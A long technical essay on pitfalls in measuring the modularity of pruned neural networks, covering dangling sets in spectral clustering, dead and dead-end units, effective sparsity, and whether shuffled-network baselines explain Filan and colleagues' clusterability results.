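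Dangling sets also crowd out other structure in spectral clustering. In another theorem, Zhang and Rohe show that a graph with M separate g-dangling sets has at least M/2 eigenvalues below 1/(g − 1), provided the rest of the graph has a volume of at least 4g². For each dangling set, they build a test vector that is zero outside the set. The expression that the eigenvectors minimize equals 1/(2g − 1) for each test vector. The sum of the M smallest eigenvalues can't exceed the sum of these values, so at least half of those eigenvalues must be below 1/(g − 1).

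In the example with two genuine groups, the eigenvector that separates them has an eigenvalue of about 0.5. With enough dangling sets of four vertices, dozens of eigenvalues lie below 1/3. An algorithm that uses only the eigenvectors with the twelve smallest eigenvalues may then leave out the one that separates the groups.

### A test on edges the algorithm had not seen

Zhang and Rohe tested this on 37 real networks, including social networks, road maps and web links, the largest with about 2.4 million vertices. They randomly set aside half of each network's edges and kept the largest connected component of the remaining half. They then used spectral clustering to split that component in two and computed the conductance of the smaller part, once on the edges used for clustering and once on the set-aside edges.

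Ordinary spectral clustering tended to split off parts with a few hundred vertices or fewer. These parts had low conductance on the training edges, but some had a conductance of 1 on the held-out edges, meaning that no held-out edge ran inside them. Zhang and Rohe call this catastrophic overfitting. A regularized version of the algorithm, described below, had higher conductance on the training edges but avoided these failures, and its smaller parts often had thousands of vertices.

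This test is less decisive for neural networks. In a social network, the recorded edges are partly a matter of chance, so a second sample might connect a dangling set to the rest, but the weights of a trained network are not a sample of anything larger. A group of units that pruning has detached has no outgoing edges in either half of the weights, so it can pass the test. The group really is detached, but this doesn't show how the rest of the network is organized.

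### The networks that Filan and colleagues retrained

Some of the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty had an n-cut near zero, apparently because small groups of units were effectively disconnected from everything else. The researchers felt that these scores did not reflect the clusterability of the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero.

L2 regularization is a plausible cause of a lower n-cut because a unit whose weights have all become tiny, but not zero, still counts as a vertex. The n-cut depends only on ratios, so multiplying all the weights attached to a cluster by 0.001 leaves that cluster's contribution unchanged. A few units with tiny weights to one another and far smaller weights to the rest of the network therefore add about as little to the n-cut as a detached group.

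Retraining made the L2 averages more representative of most of the networks, but Filan and colleagues were then selecting networks by the quantity they were measuring. They say only that the near-zero scores were occasional, so the size of the effect is unknown. The five pruned L2 networks they kept for MNIST averaged 8.335. If they discarded one network with a score of zero for every five they kept, the average over all six would be 6.95. That drop of 1.4 is larger than the difference between 8.335 and the 8.880 for pruned networks trained without a penalty.

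The selection probably also missed milder cases. An n-cut near zero requires all twelve terms to be small, which takes about eleven cut-off groups. A network with two or three such groups would have scored around 6 or 7 and passed the selection. On average, the pruned L2 networks scored 0.26 below their shuffles on MNIST and 0.22 below on Fashion-MNIST, and on each dataset three of the five scored below all their shuffles. One cut-off group in one or two of the five networks could produce average differences of this size. Without the cluster sizes, there is no way to tell whether that happened.

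The results for the small convolutional networks are more suggestive. Before pruning, those trained on MNIST with an L2 penalty had an average n-cut of 8.050, while their shuffles averaged 10.252. On Fashion-MNIST the averages were 9.303 and 10.578, and all ten networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. After pruning, the average n-cut rose to 10.754 on MNIST and 10.445 on Fashion-MNIST, and no network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. When the same architecture was trained without a penalty, pruning lowered the n-cut slightly.

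Groups of channels cut off from the rest of the network would explain this reversal. Pruning would set their tiny weights to zero, which isolates the channels and removes them from the graph, along with the clusters that had added almost nothing to the normalized cut. This is an inference from the averages, but it fits Filan and colleagues' conclusion that L1 and L2 sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks". Filan's 2024 dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, includes the study and still lists L2 among the conditions that promote clusterability "in some cases".

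### Removing small pieces from the score

The simplest remedy is to keep only the largest connected component, in the trained network and in every shuffled copy. Von Luxburg recommends making sure the graph is connected, or has only a few components, unless one is certain the components are the right clusters. Keeping only the largest component removes detached fragments but not dangling sets. Zhang and Rohe did this in their test, and ordinary spectral clustering still failed. The remedy also misses groups that are connected to the rest by tiny weights. If a network had divided into two large, independent streams, it would delete one of them, even though that stream is a clear module.

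Reporting the size, volume and n-cut term of every cluster lets readers see whether, for example, three of the twelve clusters are pairs of units with a term of zero. This doesn't require deleting any of the network. But it doesn't correct the score, and it can't recover divisions in the main part of the network that the algorithm missed because it used some of its clusters on fragments.

Regularized spectral clustering addresses both problems by adding a weak edge between every pair of vertices. Each of these edges has a weight of τ/N, so every vertex gains about τ in degree. Zhang and Rohe show that the method approximately minimizes a modified conductance, which they call CoreCut. For a set S with |S| vertices and no more than half of the total volume:

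CoreCut(S) = [cut(S) + (τ/N)·|S|·(N − |S|)] / [vol(S) + τ·|S|]

For small sets with few edges, the added terms dominate, and CoreCut is close to 1. For large sets with many edges, it stays closer to the ordinary conductance. The table applies the formula to an unweighted graph as large as the pruned MLP, with 1,818 vertices and a mean degree of 44:

| Cluster | τ = 0 | τ = 3 | τ = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
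| Detached pair | 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Dangling set of six | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| One twelfth of the bulk, with half of its edge weight leaving | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| One twelfth of the bulk, without structure | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With τ = 3, a genuine cluster already scores better than the fragments, but the fragments still score better than a structureless cluster, so they would still lower the score in a network without real groups. With τ = 44, the fragments no longer score better than a structureless cluster, but the genuine cluster's advantage over a structureless one shrinks by half because the added edges now make up half of the graph's total weight. It therefore makes sense to use the regularized graph only to find the partition and then score that partition on the original graph, as Zhang and Rohe do.

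Researchers disagree about the best τ. Qin and Rohe (2013), in *Regularized Spectral Clustering under the Degree-Corrected Stochastic Blockmodel*, recommend a value close to the average degree, which Zhang and Rohe also used. Zhang and Rohe derive bounds showing that, roughly, τ must be much larger than the mean degree of the peripheral set and much smaller than the mean degree of the set one hopes to find. They admit that these bounds are hard to use in practice because nobody knows the sets in advance.

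Dall'Amico, Couillet and Tremblay (2019), in *Optimal Laplacian regularization for sparse spectral community detection*, argue for smaller values that depend on how distinct the groups are. For two equally large groups, with edge probabilities proportional to a within groups and b between them, their formula is:

τ = ((a + b)/(a − b))² − 1

If edges within groups are three times as likely as edges between groups, τ is 3. τ rises as the groups become harder to distinguish, and it is of the same order as the average degree at the point where no algorithm can detect them. This explains why setting τ to the average degree usually works, although smaller values gave better partitions in their simulations. They also show how to estimate τ from the graph without knowing the groups.

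Other methods also choose τ from the data. Joseph and Yu (2013), in *Impact of regularization on Spectral Clustering*, estimate a bound on the error in the eigenvectors for each candidate τ. They find that regularization is useful when some vertices belong to no clear cluster, which may well be true of many units in a neural network. *Network cross-validation by edge sampling* (2016) hides some pairs of vertices, fills in the missing values and selects the τ whose partition changes least. *Network Cross-Validation and Model Selection via Subsampling* (2025) clusters overlapping parts of the network and selects the τ that best predicts the remaining edges.

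The average degree has an advantage over all these fitted values of τ when comparing a network with its shuffles. A layer shuffle preserves the total weight, so the average degree changes only if the number of isolated units does. A τ fitted separately to each graph could differ between a network and its shuffles, which might explain some of the difference in their scores.

In an MLP, the added edges also join units that no weight can connect, because they are in the same layer or in non-adjacent layers. Adding weak edges only between adjacent layers would match the architecture, but it would require changing Zhang and Rohe's formula, which applies when an edge is added between every pair of units.

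## Dead, isolated and dead-end units

Pruning and training leave some units with no useful role in the network. A few form the detached fragments that lower the n-cut, but many stay attached to the rest of the graph and are harder to notice. A useless unit's effect on the score depends on what made it useless and on whether the graph is built from weights or activations.

### How units become useless

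An isolated unit has lost all its weights. Its degree is zero, so an algorithm that divides each row of the Laplacian by the degree divides by zero. A cluster of only isolated units has no edges to cut and no volume, so its n-cut term is 0/0. Isolated units don't change Q, since they add nothing to the edge weight or the volumes. Filan and colleagues leave isolated units out of the graph so that spectral clustering can run. They don't describe a filter for other kinds of useless units.

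A dead-end unit still has edges but lies on no path from input to output. Usually it has lost all its incoming weights or all its outgoing ones, but it can also have some of each if all the edges on one side connect to other dead-end units. A dead-end unit with one or two edges can belong to a fragment or a dangling set. One with many edges stays in the bulk of the graph and adds weight that carries no signal.

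Magnitude pruning does not clear away dead-end units. Once a unit has no outgoing weights, its incoming weights no longer affect the network's error. Training without a weight penalty therefore leaves them unchanged, and the larger ones survive every later round of pruning.

A dead ReLU unit still has all its weights, but its sum is negative on every input in the data, so its output is always zero. Training rarely revives it. The incoming weights get no gradient from the error because the ReLU is flat for negative sums, and the outgoing weights get none because they multiply an output of zero. In a weight graph, the unit looks like any other. If it died early, its weights are still close to their random starting values, and its edges connect the live clusters at random. An L1 or L2 penalty shrinks these weights toward zero, since no error gradient opposes it. Pruning can then remove them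 and leave the unit isolated.

Finally, some units have a constant, nonzero output. The simplest case is a hidden unit without incoming weights, which always outputs the ReLU of its bias. It acts like an extra bias in the next layer, so it affects the network's output but carries no information about the input. Its outgoing edges still count in full in the modularity calculation.

Input pixels can be constant too. Some pixels at the edge of the MNIST images are black in every picture, so the weights leaving them never get a gradient from the error. In a network trained without a penalty, these weights keep their random initial values, but they are included in the graph in the same way as trained weights.

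Batch normalization rescales each channel by the mean and standard deviation of its recent values. Where it sits between two convolutional layers, Filan and colleagues divide the weights by the moving standard deviation before building the graph. A nearly constant channel has a standard deviation near zero, so this division can give it very heavy edges.

### Undefined correlations

The edges of an activation graph come from correlations between units. A correlation is the covariance of two units divided by the product of their standard deviations, so a constant unit gives 0/0. Some software returns an error value, which alerts the researcher. An ordinary-looking number is worse, because the researcher may not notice the problem.

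Suppose two units are constant over 1,000 inputs, but rounding errors leave each value 10⁻⁸ away from the computed mean. The sum of the products and the denominator are then both 10⁻¹³, so the correlation is 1. Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The correlation is then 0.00001 with a constant of 10⁻⁸, 0.09 with 10⁻¹², and 0.99 with 10⁻¹⁵.

Rank correlations can fail in a similar way. If the code ranks values with a plain sort that leaves ties in their original order, every constant unit gets the same ranks, so any two of them have a correlation of exactly 1.

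Constant units can create a large spurious module if they are given correlations of 1 with one another and 0 with the rest. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 units are constant, and the squared correlations among the 900 live units average 0.01, with no group structure. Edges among the constant units then make up 4,950 of a total edge weight of about 9,000, and separating them from the live units gives a Q of 0.49 and an n-cut of zero. If the constant value is zero, as in dead ReLU units, a lesion test would expose the module as spurious, because silencing its units has no effect on the network's output on the data.

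Hod and colleagues avoid some of these undefined correlations by using each unit's sum before the ReLU. Correlations are then undefined only for units whose sum is constant. But this makes dead ReLU units look alive, because their sums vary from input to input even though they never rise above zero. Units without outgoing weights also look alive, whether the graph uses values from before or after the ReLU.

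*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) treats constant units differently depending on the measure. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only later learns the underlying rule. Leon trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and various combinations of added mechanisms, such as competition between units. One task was sparse parity, in which each of the 40 inputs is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of three of them.

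Leon counts a unit as dead if its average absolute activity, summed over the classes, is at most 10⁻¹². In one configuration, an average of 83.3 percent of the units were dead across 20 runs. The study excludes units with negligible variance from the mean absolute correlation, which was 0.129 in that configuration. If all pairs involving a dead unit had counted as zero, the mean would have been below 0.004.

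Another measure, purity, is the share of a unit's activity that falls in its most active class. With two classes, no live unit can score below 0.5, but the average purity in this configuration was 0.096, apparently because dead units were counted as zeros. A second configuration, with 55.9 percent dead units, had an average purity of 0.268. Dividing each average by the share of live units gives about 0.57 for the first configuration and 0.61 for the second, so nearly all of the difference came from the number of dead units.

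The share of dead units also varied greatly with the task. With every mechanism except threshold modulation switched on, it was 58.5 percent on sparse parity and zero on a second task, noisy XOR. Leon used different training settings for the two tasks. These are small experimental networks, so their rates are weak evidence of how many units are dead in a large model.

### A ten-unit example

A small network shows how much the useless units can change the score. It has three inputs with values between 0 and 1, six hidden units and one output. Every nonzero weight is 1.

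| Unit | Layer | Receives from | Sends to | Bias | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | – | 4, 7 | – | Live |
| 2 | Input | – | 5, 7 | – | Live |
| 3 | Input | – | 6 | – | Dead end |
| 4 | Hidden | 1 | 10 | 0 | Live |
| 5 | Hidden | 2 | 10 | 0 | Live |
| 6 | Hidden | 3 | Nothing | 0 | Dead end |
| 7 | Hidden | 1, 2 | 10 | −3 | Dead ReLU |
| 8 | Hidden | Nothing | 10 | 0.5 | Constant |
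| 9 | Hidden | Nothing | Nothing | 0 | Isolated |
| 10 | Output | 4, 5, 7, 8 | – | 0 | Live |

Unit 7 computes x₁ + x₂ − 3, which is never above −1, so it always outputs zero. Unit 8 always outputs 0.5. The network therefore outputs x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which depends on only two of the three inputs.

The next table gives the lowest n-cut of any two-cluster division, and the Q of that division. Each row excludes one more kind of useless unit than the row before it.

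| Units removed | Smaller cluster | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated unit 9 | 3 and 6 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Also the dead ends 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | 0.667 | 0.125 |
| Also the constant unit 8 | 1 and 4 | 0.700 | 0.122 |
| Also the dead ReLU unit 7 | 1 and 4 | 0.533 | 0.219 |

Removing units that have no effect on the output can make a network look either less or more modular. If we drop only the isolated unit, as Filan and colleagues do, the n-cut is 0, and the smaller cluster consists of two units that have no effect on the output. Removing them too raises the n-cut to 0.667. Removing the dead ReLU unit lowers the n-cut from 0.700 to 0.533, because its edges join the stream that starts at input 1 to the one that starts at input 2.

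Even the final 0.533 says little about specialization. The five remaining units form a chain, and any chain is easy to cut.

An activation graph built from sums before the ReLU would also misrepresent unit 7. The unit's sum differs from the network's output only by a constant, so the two have a correlation of exactly 1, and the graph would give this dead unit the strongest possible edge to the output.

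### Effective sparsity

In *Connectivity Matters*, Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) call the usual measure of sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, direct sparsity. They argue that researchers should instead report effective sparsity, which also counts the nonzero weights that lie on no path from input to output. In their example, pruning removes 11 of 21 connections, for a direct sparsity of 52 percent. Five of the ten remaining connections belong to units cut off from the input or the output, so the effective sparsity is 16/21, or 76 percent.

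Vysogorets and Kempe randomly removed 99 percent of the weights of LeNet-300-100, an MLP for MNIST with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. Counting only the removed weights gives a hundredfold compression, but the effective compression was about a thousandfold because roughly nine in ten of the surviving weights did nothing.

A short calculation, not from the paper, explains this result. Only 10 of the last layer's 1,000 weights survive, so only about 10 of the 100 units in the second hidden layer still have an outgoing weight. Those units receive about 29 surviving weights, which come from about 27 units in the first hidden layer. Every weight into any other hidden unit is a dead end.

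| Weights between | Original | Nonzero after pruning | On a path to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and hidden layer 1 | 235,200 | 2,352 | 216 |
| Hidden layers 1 and 2 | 30,000 | 300 | 29 |
| Hidden layer 2 and outputs | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 266,200 | 2,662 | 255 |

The expected compression is 266,200/255, or about 1,040, which agrees with the measured value. Most of the loss comes from the narrow output layer, where pruning 99 percent of the weights leaves too few to connect the units that feed into it.

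LAMP, a form of magnitude pruning that adjusts the share of weights it removes from each layer, also reached a point in every architecture tested where at least 90 percent of the remaining weights were inactive. With plain magnitude pruning after training, the actual density of ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, was only about a hundredth of its reported density once direct sparsity was just above 99 percent.

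SynFlow, by contrast, left almost no inactive weights. It prunes in 100 rounds and scores each weight by the paths that run through it, so a weight on no path scores zero and is removed in the next round. Purely convolutional networks also had smaller gaps, because several weights link each pair of channels and pruning has to remove them all to break the link.

At moderate pruning levels the difference is usually small. Vysogorets and Kempe say it may be negligible up to compression rates of 10 to 100, although in LeNet-300-100 it was already substantial below 100. The pruned networks of Filan and colleagues have a direct compression of 10, so inactive weights probably make up only a small part of their graphs. But even a small part is enough to distort the n-cut if it contains a few detached pairs.

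To find the inactive weights, Vysogorets and Kempe replace every weight with its absolute value, remove the ReLUs, set all inputs to 1 and add up the outputs. They then multiply each weight by the gradient of this sum with respect to that weight. The result is the total strength of all paths from input to output through that weight, and it is zero exactly when no such path exists.

This test has two flaws. It passes dead ReLU units because their weights are intact, and it doesn't account for biases, which pruning normally leaves alone. Vysogorets and Kempe define a connection as inactive if the output never depends on its value, and they equate this with lying on no path from the input. But a unit with no incoming weights and a positive bias still sends a constant to the next layer, so changing its outgoing weights changes the output even though they lie on no such path. In the ten-unit example,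 deleting unit 8 turns x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 into x₁ + x₂.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) encountered both dead ends and leftover biases in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. To find the small part of an image-recognition network that computes one chosen channel, they scored each kernel (the grid of weights between two channels) by its influence on that channel, kept the highest-scoring kernels and did not retrain. They measured connectivity in a version of AlexNet that they had trained with a sparsity penalty.

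At the three highest pruning levels, some of the resulting circuits had no path left from the image to the target channel:

| Kernels kept | Circuits with no path to the target |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 29.8 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 80.7 percent |

Hamblin and colleagues found no completely disconnected circuits at the lower pruning levels they tested. Many connected circuits still contained dead-end kernels, which they could remove without changing the circuit's function. The disconnection rates concern paths to a single channel, so they probably overstate how easily a whole network with many outputs would disconnect.

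### Shuffling brings units back

A layer shuffle can reconnect units that pruning had cut off, so a trained network and its shuffled copies may differ in how many working units they have. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues measured this in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), after finding that pruning an untrained network worked just as well when they randomly rearranged the positions of the pruned weights within each layer. They suspected the reason might be that the rearranged networks had more working weights.

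They counted the weights that lie on any path from input to output, before and after shuffling, for four pruning methods and four convolutional networks. At the highest sparsities where magnitude pruning after training preserves full accuracy, shuffling increased the count by at most 0.26 percent. At the highest sparsities they tested, the largest increase was 3.5 percent. In a few cases the count fell slightly, because shuffling can also disconnect weights.

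By this count, shuffling hardly matters. The number of units, however, changed dramatically for networks pruned with SynFlow:

| Network | Sparsity | Units with no weights left | Same, after shuffling | Change in working weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 73.8% | 31% | 1% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | 93.1% | 52% | 0% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.5% | 69% | 3.5% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.2% | 29% | 13% | 0.00% |

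SynFlow tends to remove all of a unit's weights. Once a unit loses some of its outgoing weights, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so SynFlow is more likely to prune them in the next round. Shuffling then moves some of the surviving weights to the empty units.

The number of units affects a modularity score because it changes the mean degree. In ResNet-18, shuffling raises the share of units with any weights from 31 to 96.5 percent. In an unweighted graph, spreading the same number of edges over about three times as many units cuts the mean degree to about a third, which by the square-root law raises the Q of a random graph by a factor of about 1.8. For this reason alone, the shuffled copies would look more modular, and the trained network less modular by comparison.

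Frankle and colleagues pruned before training, and the effect depended strongly on the method. Magnitude pruning emptied fewer than 1 percent of the units in each network, so there were almost none for shuffling to restore. Magnitude pruning after training may remove weights less evenly across units, since training makes some units much more important than others.

Each input pixel in the MLP of Filan and colleagues has 256 weights. If every layer is 90 percent sparse, the chance that a random shuffle leaves a given pixel with no nonzero weights is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about 2 in a trillion. The shuffled copies therefore contain essentially no isolated pixels, however many the trained network has. Networks trained with a penalty could have many, because the penalty shrinks the weights of pixels that are always black.

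Each unit in the last hidden layer has only 10 weights to the output layer, and the chance that all 10 are zero is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so about 89 of the layer's 256 units are dead ends in a typical copy. About 2,300 of the roughly 40,000 surviving weights lead to these units, and excluding those weights raises the effective sparsity to 90.6 percent. The dead ends have about 26 incoming edges each, so they don't form fragments. The trained network may have more or fewer dead ends, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

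### How to clean a network before scoring it

The following procedure removes every kind of useless unit described above. It combines the path test with a check on data because neither is enough by itself.

1. Run a large set of inputs through the network, including some that played no part in training. Record the output of every unit after the ReLU, and the values of the input units themselves.
2. Find the input and hidden units with a constant output c. For each weight w leading from such a unit to a unit in the next layer, add w·c to the receiving unit's bias and set w to zero. For a dead ReLU unit or an always-black pixel, c is zero and the bias stays the same.
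3. Delete every hidden unit that has no incoming or no outgoing weights, together with its remaining weights. Repeat until there are none left. Then leave out any input or output that has no weights.
4. Run the same inputs through the cleaned network and check that its outputs match the original ones up to rounding error.
5. Build the graph from the remaining units and compute the score. Report how many units of each kind were removed, and the score before cleaning.

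The repetition in step 3 matters because deleting one unit can leave another without incoming or outgoing weights. When the repetition ends, every remaining hidden unit has a neighbor in the layer before and the layer after. Each therefore lies on a path from an input to an output, so no dead ends are left. In the ten-unit example, the procedure moves the 0.5 from unit 8 into the output's bias, deletes units 6 to 9 and leaves out input 3. The output is still x₁ + x₂ + 0.5.

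Step 2 needs a tolerance because rounding can make a constant unit appear to vary slightly, and the choice of tolerance can affect the result. Leon calls a unit dead only if its total activity is at most 10⁻¹², but counts it as active on an input only if its activity exceeds 10⁻⁴ for sparse parity or 10⁻⁷ for noisy XOR. A unit with outputs around 10⁻⁸ is therefore neither dead nor ever active. Anyone who uses a looser tolerance should check how far the outputs move in step 4.

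A unit that is silent on all the recorded inputs may still respond to a rare input outside that set. Removing the unit preserves the network's function on the recorded inputs, but not necessarily on others. A larger and more varied set of inputs reduces this risk.

In convolutional networks, moving a constant into the biases is not always exact. Many of these networks pad the image with zeros before applying the kernels, so a constant channel contributes less near the border than in the middle, while a bias adds the same amount everywhere. Hamblin and colleagues instead simply deleted the biases of channels that had lost all their kernels. This made a difference only when they kept less than 10 percent of the kernels, and the difference was usually small. Sometimes the circuit matched the original channel better afterward.

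The comparison networks need cleaning too. If researchers clean the trained network first and then shuffle its matrices, the network and its shuffled copies start with the same units, and shuffling can't reconnect a unit that pruning had disconnected. Shuffling can still create new dead-end units, especially next to a narrow output layer. Repeating step 3 on each copy removes them, but leaves the copies with fewer units than the trained network, so researchers should report the number of units lost alongside the score.

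## What pruning did to the scores of trained networks

Filan and colleagues don't describe removing all useless units, but they scored each network just before pruning began and again at the end of training, comparing it with 50 layer shuffles each time. If the shuffles' n-cut also falls during pruning, the way training arranged the weights can't explain that fall.

### How much of the fall the shuffles share

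The main experiments used the standard MLP, pruned from 50 to 90 percent sparsity, with five networks per condition. The last row of the table comes from a smaller MLP, with three hidden layers of 64 units each, trained ten times on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

| Training | Network's n-cut, before and after pruning | Shuffles' n-cut, before and after | Shuffles' fall as a share of the network's |
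|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.024, 8.880 | 10.165, 9.183 | 86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.884, 8.687 | 10.080, 9.032 | 88% |
| MNIST, dropout | 9.97, 8.350 | 10.30, 9.247 | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 9.698, 8.110 | 10.052, 9.131 | 58% |
| Small MNIST, smaller MLP | 10.020, 7.11 | 10.035, 7.43 | 90% |

On MNIST without dropout, pruning lowered the networks' n-cut by 1.144 and that of their shuffles, copies with the weights in random positions, by 0.982. Most of the gain in absolute clusterability therefore also appeared in the shuffles. But pruning also increased relative clusterability, measured as how far a network's n-cut lies below the average of its shuffles. This gap grew from 0.141 to 0.303 on MNIST and from 0.196 to 0.345 on Fashion-MNIST. With dropout, it grew from about 0.3 to 0.9 and 1.0 respectively. Each of the 20 larger networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, both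 before and after pruning.

The drop in the shuffled networks' n-cut roughly fits the square-root law. For random graphs with the mean degrees of the larger MLP, the bound on the twelve-cluster n-cut falls by about 0.75. The smaller MLP has 251 units and 11,968 weights, so pruning lowers its mean degree from about 95 to 9.5, and the same bound falls by 1.6. The n-cut of its shuffles fell by 2.6, which is also much more than in the larger network.

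These results don't establish that sparsity caused 86 percent of the fall on MNIST. The networks kept training for 20 epochs during pruning, and Filan and colleagues report no network that trained for those epochs without pruning. The surviving weights also changed in size, and shuffling preserves those sizes as well as the zeros. Shuffling can also reconnect units that pruning had cut off, or create new dead ends.

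More fundamentally, the effects of sparsity and arrangement don't simply add. When magnitude pruning exposes groups that already existed, the growth in the excess depends on both, so attributing it to either alone would be arbitrary.

In another experiment, before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and those between units with different tags by 0.6. After training on MNIST, these networks had an excess of 1.35, and pruning raised it to 3.45. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks only 29 percent as much as that of the unshuffled ones. The tags had nothing to do with digits, yet the final excess was about eleven times that of the ordinary pruned networks. Training may have made some use of the groups, but the large score doesn't depend on that.

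### Networks trained on noise

Filan and colleagues also tested whether the excess comes from the training procedure or from learning something. They generated images with independent random pixel values and gave each image a random label from 0 to 9. With 60,000 of these images and the usual 20 epochs before pruning, the MLP couldn't learn the labels. Its accuracy on the training images stayed at 10 percent, the same as guessing.

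Before pruning, the ten networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 10.289, inside the range for untrained networks. Pruning lowered the average to 9.336, while their shuffles averaged 9.326. None of the ten had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The result was nearly the same for the ten networks trained with dropout, which averaged 9.312, compared with 9.316 for their shuffles.

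This fall of 0.953 is 83 percent as large as the fall on MNIST, although these networks had learned nothing. This second estimate of what sparsity does without learning comes from networks that went through the pruning procedure, and it agrees well with the first estimate, which came from shuffled copies.

Another version trained the networks for 1,000 epochs, in case structure took longer to form on random data. They still couldn't classify the images, and their n-cut before pruning stayed in the range of untrained networks. After pruning, the networks trained without dropout averaged 9.332, against 9.331 for their shuffles, and again none of the 20 networks beat all its shuffles.

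The earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, reported a less clear result, using four clusters and 320 shuffles per network. Four of its 20 networks trained for 1,000 epochs scored below all their shuffles, which would happen by chance in about one network in 321. But the average scores of the networks and the shuffles were almost the same, so the paper called the experiment somewhat ambiguous. The later results show little sign of an effect, even though a test with only 50 shuffles is less demanding and should have found one more easily.

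In a third experiment, Filan and colleagues made the random labels learnable by cutting the dataset to 3,000 images, presenting them in the same order in every epoch, and training for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 more during it. All ten networks without dropout memorized every label. Their n-cut fell from 10.093 before pruning, slightly below the untrained range, to 8.746 afterward. The shuffles of the pruned networks averaged 9.154, and each network scored below all of its own shuffles.

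The networks that memorized their labels and those that couldn't learn them had the same architecture, the same kind of images and the same final sparsity. They differed in the number of images and the training schedule. More training can't explain the excess, because at 128 images per update the networks that memorized went through only 2,400 updates before pruning, compared with about 9,400 for those that learned nothing. The excess most likely depends on whether the network fitted its data. Pruning lowers the n-cut either way, but the n-cut shows an excess over the shuffles only when the network has learned something.

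The dropout networks support the same conclusion. Dropout prevented most of the memorization, leaving an average training accuracy of 21 percent, and only six of the ten networks measured as more modular than all their shuffles.

The networks that memorized random images with random labels had an excess of 0.408, larger than the 0.303 on MNIST and the 0.345 on Fashion-MNIST. This random data contains no strokes, shapes or categories for different groups of units to handle. Different groups may still have stored different images, but researchers hope to find more comprehensible sub-tasks than that. An excess of this size is therefore weak evidence of functional specialization.

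### Where pruning left the shuffles ahead

The results for convolutional networks were much less consistent. Filan and colleagues trained a small network with three 64-channel convolutional layers and a much deeper one, a version of VGG-16, on the color photographs of CIFAR-10. Each row gives averages over five networks.

| Network and training | Network's n-cut, before and after pruning | Shuffles' n-cut, before and after |
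|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | 10.687, 10.462 | 10.673, 10.034 |
| Small, MNIST, dropout | 10.688, 10.267 | 10.698, 10.073 |
| Small, Fashion-MNIST | 10.643, 10.377 | 10.671, 10.060 |
| Small, Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 10.615, 9.974 | 10.646, 9.951 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.189, 8.133 | 3.819, 3.603 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.844, 6.341 | 8.283, 7.977 |

In the small networks, pruning lowered the n-cut in all four conditions, but it lowered the shuffles' n-cut more. Before pruning, the networks and their shuffles had nearly equal n-cuts. Afterward, the unregularized MNIST networks' n-cut was 0.428 higher than their shuffles', a gap of about eleven times the shuffles' standard deviation. None of the 20 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The drop in absolute n-cut alone would suggest that pruning made these networks more modular.

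The scores of the shuffled networks fell by less than those of the shuffled MLPs, probably because their graphs lost fewer edges. Each edge stands for nine weights and disappears only when all nine are pruned, so 90 percent sparsity would remove only 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, of the edges if pruning chose weights at random. The shuffle also works differently here, since it moves whole edges between pairs of channels and keeps each edge's nine weights together.

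For VGG, the effect of pruning depended on dropout. Without dropout, pruning barely changed the score, and the shuffles were far more clusterable than the trained networks both before and after pruning. The layer shuffle is a poor baseline for these networks, because it is implausible that a randomly shuffled network has more specialized parts than a trained one. With dropout, the networks were less clusterable than their shuffles before pruning, but afterward all five were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the trained networks by 2.503 and that of the shuffles by only 0.306.

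Sparsity alone can't account for such a large difference, but a few detached groups of channels could. Three or so such groups in each network would lower the n-cut by about the observed amount. We can't tell from the average scores whether pruning detached a few small groups or divided the whole network.

A pruned MLP can also be less clusterable than its shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes ten MLPs trained without dropout on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. With four clusters, only one of these networks scored below all 320 of its shuffles after pruning, and five scored above all of theirs. Of the ten trained with dropout, nine scored below all of their shuffles. The 2021 paper leaves out these networks. It concludes that MLPs trained to classify images without an L1 or L2 penalty are reliably clusterable relative to their shuffles, which holds for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST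 but not for every image dataset.

### Does the excess follow the task?

If the excess reflected specialization, it should be larger for tasks that can be split into parts. Filan and colleagues tested this with inputs that squeezed two images side by side into the space of one. In the "same" version, the network has to name the class that both images share. In the "different" version, the two classes are independent, and the network has to give their sum modulo 10, so an 8 and a 5 give 3. A network could solve the second task by processing each half separately and then combining the results.

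| Task | Excess before pruning | Excess after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | 0.063 | 0.113 |
| MNIST, different | 0.438 | 0.721 |
| Fashion-MNIST, same | 0.137 | 0.353 |
| Fashion-MNIST, different | 0.365 | 0.409 |

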